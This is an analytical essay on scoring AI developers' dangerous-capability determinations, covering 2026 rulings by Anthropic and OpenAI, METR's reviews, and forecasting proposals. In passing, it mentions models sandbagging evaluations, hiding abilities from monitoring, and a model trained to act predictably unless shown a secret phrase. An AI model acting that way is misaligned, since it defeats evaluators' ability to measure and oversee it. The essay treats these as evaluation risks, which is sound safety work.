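# Designing a scored track record of AI dangerous-capability determinations

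## What is a dangerous-capability determination, and why score it?

A dangerous-capability determination is a dated judgment on whether a particular AI model has reached a stated level of some dangerous ability, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or doing the work of AI researchers. The company that built the model usually makes this judgment before release, and sometimes an outside evaluator makes one too. If the company judges that the model falls short of that level, it can release the model with ordinary precautions; otherwise, under its own rules, it must tighten security, add safeguards against misuse, or stop.

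Those rules appear in safety frameworks, which AI companies began to publish voluntarily in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found twelve of them in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or further review. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

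A determination is a factual claim, so it can be wrong. A scored track record would collect these claims, attach a probability to each, set in advance how to decide whether it was right, and score whoever made the claim on the result.

### How a developer reaches a determination

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the procedure. The company first picks the dangers to track: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It then sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development if it reaches Critical.

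The next step is testing, which includes elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. OpenAI's testers try to match what a capable attacker could extract. They run the model at its highest settings, use a variant that almost never refuses dangerous requests, and add the best available scaffolds, software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps. The first tests are automated, and each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the real threshold. Slower and more expensive "deep dives" can follow, such as laboratory studies, attempts by specialists to get harmful help from the model, or tests by outside organisations.

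Staff then compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. The company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations. Test scores are evidence for the finding but don't determine it, because OpenAI also calls for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Some of this may change because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

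Other developers follow much the same sequence but differ in who makes the determination and how much they specify in advance. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

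### The inability argument

Most releases rest on what safety researchers call an inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it cannot do the harm even with every safeguard removed. Google made this argument policy in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). If a model reaches none of the listed capability levels, Google deems its risk acceptable because the model should lack the abilities that a severe scenario requires.

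The argument belongs to a wider practice called the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) applied the practice to AI and hacking. They chose the inability argument because it is the simplest and best understood, and because developers were already relying on it, often without saying so.

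Their template starts with the broad claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to a test score. The developer breaks the claim into risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person without technical expertise uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer uses proxy tasks called "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Experiments or expert estimates supply a baseline for how well a cybersecurity apprentice would do on the same exercises. If the non-expert with the AI still scores below the apprentice, the developer concludes that the AI does not lift the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

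Such a chain holds only if the exercises resemble the real task closely enough that a model that fails them would also fail the real task, and if the passing mark is set correctly. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure have a reason to choose tasks the model does badly. The testers must also have drawn out the model's full ability, which they can fail to do because they put in too little effort or because the model deliberately underperforms, known as sandbagging. The template addresses these concerns with independent review, further training of the model on the test tasks, and thresholds low enough to leave a margin for error.

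### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

The main difficulty, which Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, is that failing a task doesn't prove a model is unable to do it. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong prompt, too few tools or too little computing time. A model that completes a task can do it, whatever later tests find.

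Let *E* be all the methods that an attacker could realistically use to draw out an ability, and let *s(e)* be the model's true success rate under method *e*. The largest value of *s(e)* over all of *E* is what matters for safety. Testers try only some of those methods, so, leaving aside chance and faulty grading, their best result may fall below that maximum but cannot exceed it. The shortfall is called the elicitation gap. OpenAI's framework accordingly treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The gap can be wide. Barnett and Thiergart cite a case in which new scaffolding raised one model's success rate at exploiting a type of software flaw more than tenfold.

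Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failing to find a capability in tests is not strong evidence that a model lacks it. This is too sweeping for misuse by people because, as they point out, testers only need to get more out of the model than criminals could, and testers can have versions of the model that criminals lack. They doubt that current testing meets even this lower standard. Their objection still holds for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had found. The dispute is over how much a negative result should lower the odds that the model has the capability, which depends on how often testers miss capabilities that are there.

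Suppose that before testing there is a 30% chance that a model has reached a threshold, and that models below it always fail the test. A failed test lowers that chance to about 8% if testers overlook the ability in one in five models that have it, but only to about 18% if they overlook it in half. Someone has to go back and count how often testers overlooked the ability, because arguing about methods can't establish that rate.

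Passing a test proves only that the model can do the task in that test, while a threshold concerns what the model could do in the world. A model that solves practice puzzles may still fail against a defended network, so a judge can also overestimate the danger.

This second gap matters more as models master the tests. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a capture-the-flag exercise between August and November 2025. When a model fails a test easier than the threshold, a developer can argue that it lacks the dangerous capability. Once the model passes nearly every test, the developer can no longer argue this, but the scores don't show that the model has reached the threshold, because the threshold is harder than the tests. Full scores also can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger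 one. People therefore have to judge whether a model that passes the hardest test also reaches the threshold.

OpenAI faced that situation in August 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. A model meets one version of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A set of test puzzles can't settle whether a model can do that. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded from test results and expert assessments together that it could not rule out the Critical level. Google likewise acknowledges "some level of subjective analysis" in its assessments. The more an assessment depends on judgment rather than scores, the more the past accuracy of the people judging matters, and the less evidence a reader has for checking them.

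### Capability, risk and forecasts

A capability determination is a judgment about what a model can do, but it is easily mistaken for a verdict on overall risk. On September 1, OpenAI announced that its model Astra met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, it released Astra to the public with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026). The two actions are consistent because the decision to release Astra depended on whether the safeguards were good enough.

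Risk verdicts depend on factors other than the model's ability. In its periodic Risk Reports, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and then judges whether the benefits justify it. Google assesses capability first and remaining risk afterwards, when it may consider whether other companies' public models are similarly capable. A competitor's release can therefore change Google's verdict on risk even if the ability of Google's own model hasn't changed.

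Forecasts about future models also differ from determinations. In December 2025, OpenAI told Axios that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, but it had not yet judged those models. Google uses "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If the model never reaches that level, the alert is not a false determination.

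The proposed record would score only judgments about what a model can do. Grading those judgments by whether harm followed would reward luck, since a year without harm may mean only that the safeguards held or that nobody tried to cause any. Each entry would give a probability for what a later, better examination of the same model will find.

### Four outcomes, and what a record adds

Once somebody has established whether the model had in fact reached the threshold, each determination falls into one of four cells.

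| | The model had reached the threshold | The model had not reached it |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge ruled "below"** | Miss | Correct below-threshold call |
| **The judge ruled "reached"** | Correct above-threshold call | False alarm |

One model can fill several cells, because each threshold needs its own call. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, at High but not Critical for cyberattacks, which counts as one above-threshold call and one below-threshold call. Anthropic made a below-threshold call in February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The August statement on Astra doesn't fit any cell. "Cannot rule out" is compatible with both a 5% chance and a 90% chance, so no later event could have shown it to be wrong.

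The two errors harm different people. After a miss, a dangerous model goes into use without the protections that the framework would have required, and the public bears the risk. A false alarm wastes the developer's time and money and keeps a useful model from its users. The protections can be burdensome. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, and the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. A record has to count both errors, because a judge who always ruled "reached" would never have a miss.

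OpenAI says it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of "reached" rulings that are right, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of models at the threshold that evaluators identify, so misses lower it. Both are proportions over many cases, so nobody can calculate either from a single determination, however long its supporting report.

A careful reader of one report can check the tests, notice a weak proxy and question the reasoning. What the reader cannot learn is how often reasoning of that kind has turned out right. Say a developer states 95% confidence in a below-threshold call and the call proves to be a miss. That alone means little, as one such call in twenty should fail. Now say the developer has made twenty such calls and four were misses. If the calls were independent and the confidence justified, four or more misses would occur less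 than 2% of the time, and the sensible conclusion is that the developer's "95%" should be read as something lower. The match between stated probabilities and how often events happen is called calibration, and it shows only over a series. (Calls on successive models from one company are unlikely to be fully independent, which weakens the inference without removing it.)

A series of scored determinations could also show where errors are most common. Misses might be more frequent in cybersecurity than in biology, or in determinations that relied on expert opinion after models had begun scoring near the maximum on the tests. The series would also give the share of below-threshold determinations that proved to be misses. This base rate would provide a first estimate of the error rate, and the weight to give a model's failure on a test depends on that rate.

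Only part of what scoring requires is in place. Goemans and colleagues note that the claims in their template are binary, either substantiated or not, and suggest attaching probabilities in future work. Anthropic requires each Risk Report to include a review of past changes in its safeguards, models it put to internal use since the last report, and missed goals on its safety roadmap, but not a grading of its earlier threshold determinations.

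## Could the determinations published in 2026 be scored?

Most of the determinations published in 2026 could not be scored as published. Scoring a determination requires a date, a named model, a threshold with fixed wording, a probability, a time horizon (a date for checking the claim) and a result, named in advance, that would refute it.

The table applies these tests to five determinations. Three come from Anthropic's periodic assessments of its own models, the *Risk Report* (2026) of February and the *Risk Report* (2026) of August. The other two are OpenAI's August statement on its model Astra and its determination on a newer model in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17.

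| Ruling | Date | Named model | Fixed threshold | Probability | Time horizon | Way to be proved wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February: Claude Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, August: AI has not yet doubled the pace of its progress | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Anthropic, August: its models cannot replace scarce experts in making novel weapons | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
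| OpenAI, August: Astra may be at Critical for cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, November: GPT-6.2 Sol is below High for AI self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |

OpenAI gets "partly" for its thresholds because it publishes definitions but was rewriting its framework in August. Anthropic made a determination, changed the threshold, and then made another determination, which an outside reviewer doubted.

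### February: a survey of 16 people

In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was neither at nor very close to the point of fully automating research and development in key fields. It used AI research as a proxy for the other fields because that is the field it understands best.

The tests of Opus 4.6 could no longer support the ruling. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal AI research set. The designer of another set had chosen 0.6 as the "rule-out" line, meaning that a model scoring lower could not match an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so that set could no longer rule out that the model was that capable.

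Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, with better scaffolding and tools, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to Anthropic, none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold. Staff said the model could not manage week-long, ambiguous tasks alone and did not know the organisation well enough to set priorities.

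METR, the testing organisation, obtained the questions and examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The lowest available answer to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same result as sixteen who each put it at 1%. The survey could therefore support only "probably not", a much weaker claim than a developer needs before it leaves out safeguards.

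Five of the 16 people had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied low risk. One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering something else, but METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. A correct summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text and dropped the objection from an updated version of its review. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of those conversations.

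The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the higher safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR, having run controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, also doubted that staff can judge such things well at all.

METR's objection to the logic was that AI progress could speed up enormously without full automation. This could happen if AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of research. A better survey would not have answered that objection. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover models that "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. The February evidence mainly addressed full automation,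 so the same ruling could turn out to be right about automation but wrong about acceleration.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, namely its own tests of the model and months of public use without any credible account of the model automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

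If someone had to resolve the February determination today, the best ruling would be "correct". A record that scored only right and wrong would give Anthropic full credit for a conclusion that its published evidence did not establish. Probabilities would help, and METR recommended that the staff survey add an answer such as "<1% chance" or let staff enter any percentage. That would have produced up to 16 forecasts to score. The survey question also had a three-month deadline, which the official determination lacked.

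### August: new thresholds and revised verdicts

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14. By then it had rewritten two thresholds, and both changes affect what a later reader can score.

One concerned novel chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. The new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic concluded that its models may give people trying to make these weapons significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Those models would have been hard to place below the old one.

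This does not make February's call a miss. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not provide uplift to well-resourced groups making novel weapons, and the August statement covers newer and stronger models. A developer may also have good reasons to raise a threshold, for instance if the old one applied to models that add little to the danger. But whoever keeps the record has to score each call against the threshold as it was worded when the call was made. Otherwise the developer could change the result of a past call by revising its policy.

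The other change made scoring easier. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, summarises the new AI research threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). For a model to meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, not from more computing power or other inputs. The new threshold covers acceleration without full automation, which METR had complained was left out, and it includes a number that somebody can try to measure.

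Anthropic determined that it had not reached this threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products and systems, and this had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident than it had been in February because its clearest tests no longer detected improvements.

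Several of February's risk verdicts changed too, and a record of capability calls should ignore most of those changes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, lists the main ones:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons (safeguards).** Anthropic revised the February verdict for the worse after discovering that some of its protective filters had been off for eleven months. The models were no more capable than Anthropic had thought. A capability call from February is therefore untouched.
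- **Misalignment in high-stakes settings (risk).** This verdict rose from "very low" to "low". It combines the chance that a model has hidden abilities, the chance that it has harmful tendencies and the chance that monitoring would catch it. Only the part about hidden abilities is a capability claim.
- **AI research (partly capability).** The blogger describes this verdict as staying at "low". In February, however, Anthropic's summary table had it at "very low", while the body of the same report used "low" in one place and "very low" in another. Whether Anthropic revised its view depends on which sentence the reader takes as the verdict.

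Outsiders can review a risk verdict without being able to score it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed one such verdict for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. A review like theirs can find a weak step in the argument, but it can't determine whether the capability part is right or wrong unless Anthropic states that part separately.

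The August rulings get only a "partly" for naming their models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had built a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and identified it only as "Model 2". A record can use a code name, provided the company keeps the model and later confirms which one it was. Outsiders can't retest the model until the company gives them access.

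### Had Anthropic already reached the threshold?

On November 5, METR cast doubt on the August ruling. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

METR had seen a private version of the August report that was less certain than the public one. Markus Brinsa, a technology commentator, describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of 2, while its private central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress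 had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that describing the speed-up as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

This is the clearest case in 2026 for attaching probabilities to determinations. A central estimate just below the threshold of 2, and more likely to be too high than too low, implies that the chance of the true figure being above 2 was less than one half, but not necessarily small. Anthropic might honestly have published a probability of, say, 35% that it had reached the threshold. Readers of the public version had no way to tell that from 5%. If the determination later proves wrong, a 5% forecast would be a serious error, while a 35% forecast would be an unremarkable one.

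METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study, tried to measure the acceleration itself. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Their main statistical analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

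If 2 is the middle of METR's estimate, the chance that the rate had more than doubled by October was about one half. The chance for July is harder to estimate. Better data would narrow the range, but three choices in the wording of the threshold could still change the answer.

The threshold's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared October with an average over nineteen months, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic. If the fastest sustained rate was 10% above that average, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.7. An Associated Press story published by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), used a third baseline, Anthropic's pace a year earlier.

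A scorer would also have to decide how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. If progress had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised the rate by a factor of about 1.8. That would meet the threshold, because overall progress would have doubled and AI would plausibly be the cause. But Benzinga describes Anthropic's August figure as a comparison between research with AI and research without it, and on that measure 1.8 is still "not yet a factor of 2".

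The choice of models also affects such estimates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that an estimate of about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) rose to about 1.9 once METR included recent models that Anthropic had not released. He argues that one could still explain the data from public models alone as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

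Staff opinion would not have settled the question, because employees can work much faster without the company's model development speeding up as much. Experiments still have to wait for computing time, and many of them fail. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since the company's models were improving only perhaps twice as fast. There was a similar gap in February, when the median respondent to the 16-person survey reported a productivity gain of 100%, while Anthropic's best estimate was that the pace of progress had been fairly steady.

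Three answers to whether Anthropic had reached its threshold appeared that week. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR thought it plausible that the company had done so by July. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Only Cotra took a position that later evidence could clearly contradict. METR's "plausible" is as vague as the statements METR was reviewing. A scored record would have to hold reviewers to the same standard as developers.

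Nor can the public easily resolve the dispute from what is available, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### OpenAI's rulings on GPT-6.2

OpenAI's November determinations are easier to score. The company published them for two models at once, GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the text. OpenAI determined that both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It also determined that Astra, but not Sol, meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research.

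That makes five explicit above-threshold calls and one explicit below-threshold call. There are also implied calls. By placing both models at High in biology, OpenAI implied that neither had reached Critical, and the stronger safeguards depend on that call. Mowshowitz doubted that the models belonged at Critical but was not confident that they didn't. A record of only the explicit calls would omit this implied one, even though an error in it could matter more than an error about Sol.

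Of the five determinations in the table, the one on Sol is the best candidate for scoring. It is unqualified and names the model, and the model is public, so outsiders can keep trying to elicit stronger capabilities from it. Astra is a useful comparison because OpenAI judged the two models on the same day and put them on opposite sides of the threshold. If better elicitation brought Sol up to the level Astra had shown in November, that would be good evidence that the determination on Sol was wrong. To make the determination scorable, OpenAI would have needed to add only a probability, a date and a description of what result would change its mind.

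The same can't be said of comparisons between companies. Anthropic's Risk Reports do not treat cyberattacks as one of their main threats, so they have no counterpart to OpenAI's Critical ruling. Mowshowitz calls this omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Both companies rule on AI research, but OpenAI's threshold is "High" and Anthropic's is a doubled rate of progress. Two developers could therefore have equally good records, one because it judges well and the other because it has set itself easier questions.

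### What a precautionary call asserts

Sometimes a developer treats a model as above a threshold only because it can't rule that out. Anthropic did so in 2025 with Claude Opus 4, and its February 2026 report still relied on that decision. The company was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for ASL-3 protections, its enhanced safeguards against misuse for weapons and against theft of the model.

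The main numerical evidence came from a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the internet-only group's plans at 25% and the Opus 4 group's at 63%, or 2.53 times as high. This was below the threshold of 2.8 times that Anthropic had set. But 2.8 times 25% is 70%, which is within the trial's stated margin of 13 percentage points around 63%. All the participants made critical errors. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, reached only 1.7 times the control score, and Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-3 for that model.

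It would be wrong to read the decision on Opus 4 as a claim that the model had probably reached the level. The decision makes sense at much lower odds. Let *p* be the probability that a model has reached the threshold, *M* the harm from leaving a dangerous model without safeguards, and *F* the cost of protecting a harmless one. Protecting the model is the better choice whenever *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means whenever

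*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should apply the safeguards at any probability *p* above 5%. "We cannot rule it out" then means only that *p* is above 5%, and a reader who doesn't know how much worse the developer considers a miss can't work out even that threshold.

If Opus 4 turns out to have been below the threshold, Anthropic will not have made a false factual claim. When developers protect models that have a 10% chance of being above the threshold, most of those models should turn out to be below it. Counting each of them as an error would penalise caution and push developers towards ruling "below" instead.

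Leaving precautionary calls out of the record would be too generous, though, because a developer could then avoid being scored by never ruling anything out. In principle, a long series of these calls can be tested. If each call asserts a probability above 5% that the model has reached the threshold, some of the models should prove to have reached it. But because 5% is so low, about 59 independent calls would all have to be on models that proved to be below the threshold before that result had less than a 5% chance of occurring under the developer's claim. No developer will make that many calls on comparable models soon.

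A precautionary call can also become an ordinary one, as the August call on Astra did by September 1, after OpenAI had gathered more evidence. If OpenAI had published a probability in August, it could have been compared with the September ruling, although a company's second opinion of its own model is a weak way to resolve a forecast. Anthropic, by contrast, did not repeat the weapons trial on Opus 4.6 and reported Opus 4's result instead.

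Google's alert thresholds avoid this ambiguity because they are openly forecasts. A developer making a precautionary call can avoid it by publishing the safeguard decision and the probability separately. Anthropic could have given Opus 4 the same protections, which did not depend on a high probability, and published an estimate of, say, 30% that it had reached the threshold, which someone could later have scored.

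## Who has proposed making such judgments checkable?

Researchers have proposed most of the parts of a scored record: graded predictions, precisely worded questions, probabilities that trigger action, and published evidence. No proposal combines them all, and a brief search found no operating registry of dangerous-capability determinations.

### Grading a developer's predictions

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a way to test how well developers understand what their test results imply about untested situations. A developer would see the results of some initial tests and then predict how the model will do on a separate set. Chan reasons that a developer who can't predict those results probably can't predict how the model will behave in public use, where conditions vary far more.

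His worked example imagines a regulator that must approve high-risk models before release. A developer has submitted a model and its test results, and six steps follow:

1. The regulator builds a second set of tests, with more varied inputs but the same kind of task.
2. It puts the developer in a monitored setting where nobody can run the new tests on the model.
3. It describes the new tests to the developer in detail.
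4. It asks, for each test, whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
5. The developer hands over its predictions.
6. The regulator compares them with what the model actually does.

Chan treats accuracy close to 50% as evidence that the developer understands the model poorly. The regulator could then ask for more extensive testing, attach conditions such as closer monitoring to the release, or block release and further training until the developer does better in another round. The severity of the response would depend on how much harm the model could do.

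The 50% mark works only if the model passes about half of the tests. If it fails nine in ten, a developer who always answers "no" scores 90% without understanding the model. As a better standard, Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used in training. The regulator would also need a fair number of tests. On 20 evenly balanced questions, someone guessing at random gets 12 or more right about a quarter of the time, but 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

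Chan is not sure this is worth doing. A developer who worries about untested situations could simply run a wider range of tests. If those also suggest that the model is safe, the developer might be justified in releasing it even if some results were surprising. Everyone may also turn out to predict badly, in which case there would be little point in repeating the exercise for each developer. Nobody knows how much to tell the predictor, since too little information would make even a well-understood model unpredictable. Chan adds that penalising underestimates of a model's ability more heavily than overestimates would encourage developers to overestimate it.

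His doubt about simply running more tests is strong for a single release but weaker for a track record. The regulator can learn about this model from more tests, but it needs predictions to learn about the developer's judgment, which the developer will use again on the next model. A developer can also do both. If it already plans to run extra tests, writing down the expected results first takes only some staff time, and Chan suggests that developers start with internal trials of this kind.

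His scheme defines in advance the outcome to be predicted, has an outsider grade the predictions, and produces grades as soon as the tests have run. But the predictions are yes-or-no, so a developer who is 51% sure gets the same mark as one who is 99% sure. The scheme also grades predictions about test results, whereas a determination is about what the model can do when fully elicited. If the regulator elicits the model as weakly as the developer did, the developer could correctly predict every test the model fails while both of them miss the dangerous ability.

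An earlier and much stricter proposal did use probabilities. The online post *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* proposed that developers predict a model's output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each prompt the government chose, they would state the probabilities of the possible next tokens without running the model. They would pass if their average error, measured in log probabilities, stayed within a fixed tolerance.

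The author conceded that even a model with only 6.3 million parameters was probably too hard to predict this way. Readers raised other problems, including that a developer could train a model to behave predictably unless it saw a secret phrase. A developer may also be able to predict a harmful answer accurately, so predictability does not guarantee safety. In June 2023 the author stopped presenting the test as sufficient grounds for release, and in March 2024 withdrew support for the proposal altogether. Chan's version is cruder, but its questions can be about the dangerous tasks themselves.

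### Forecasts that trigger regulation

The economist Jason Abaluck proposes in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (June 2026) that regulators act on forecast probabilities. He argues that rules tied to demonstrated capabilities may take effect too late, because a dangerous ability can appear before anyone has measured it. An outside agency would run several AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every leading lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would independently estimate the chance of specified events over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the lab carried on as planned. A high enough probability would trigger regulatory action, most naturally a pause in development, which would end once the forecast had fallen and stayed down.

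Abaluck leaves the trigger level for later work, but says that a risk of human extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. He would use superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, alongside AI systems until the systems are as accurate. From data on ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability, he concluded that the best AI systems were about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than superforecasters.

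The part most useful for a scored record is his template for writing a forecast. He wants each question to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market, where traders bet real money on the answer. It therefore has to fix five things, which he illustrates with a future OpenAI model:

| What the question fixes | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives outside developers general access to GPT-7 before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
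| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Deadline | June 1, 2029 |
| Place and population | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| The model's causal role | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

Each line prevents a later argument. Without the last one, for instance, an attack might count because the attacker had once used GPT-7 to translate a web page. Somebody would still have to decide what "substantially" means, which leaves some room for argument.

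Disasters on this scale are too rare to test how good the forecasts are. Suppose the systems put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% each time. By the same arithmetic as for precautionary calls, it would take about 300 independent forecasts without a disaster to rule out a true chance of 1%.

Abaluck proposes having the same systems forecast lesser events that happen often. His examples are model release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, security incidents short of disaster, signs that models can copy themselves, and results on persuasion tests. These forecasts would show fairly soon how well calibrated the systems are and whether their inside access makes them more accurate than outside forecasters.

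This is a good idea, but calibration on one kind of event may not carry over to another. A system could reliably predict release dates, which have many precedents, and still be badly wrong about biological attacks, which have almost none, so the lesser events need to resemble the dangerous ones. One of Abaluck's examples comes close to a capability determination. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made the training of a small neural network about 52 times as fast, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. Abaluck suggests repeating the exercise with larger networks to see whether anyone can forecast the speed-ups. Such a forecast would be about what a named model can do, and testers could check it without waiting for harm.

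The pause creates a problem that Abaluck doesn't discuss. Each forecast assumes that the lab goes ahead, but when the forecast is high, the regulator stops the lab and nobody learns whether the forecast was right. The forecasts that can be checked would therefore be mostly low ones, and the record would contain little evidence on whether the systems raise too many false alarms. A record of capability determinations would have less of this problem, because evaluators can keep testing a model that its developer has decided not to release.

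Abaluck provides probabilities, deadlines, precisely worded outcomes and a way to test calibration. But his main forecasts are about harm rather than capability, and they would come from the regulator's systems, so scoring them would not test the developer's own judgment.

### Acting on the upper end of a range

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, has suggested a rule for acting on uncertain test results. He thinks evaluators could predict a range for a model's ability, though he doesn't expect them ever to prove that no future technique could draw a given ability out of it. They could also agree on a level that the ability should not reach. If the range's 95% upper bound crossed that level, the developer would treat the model differently.

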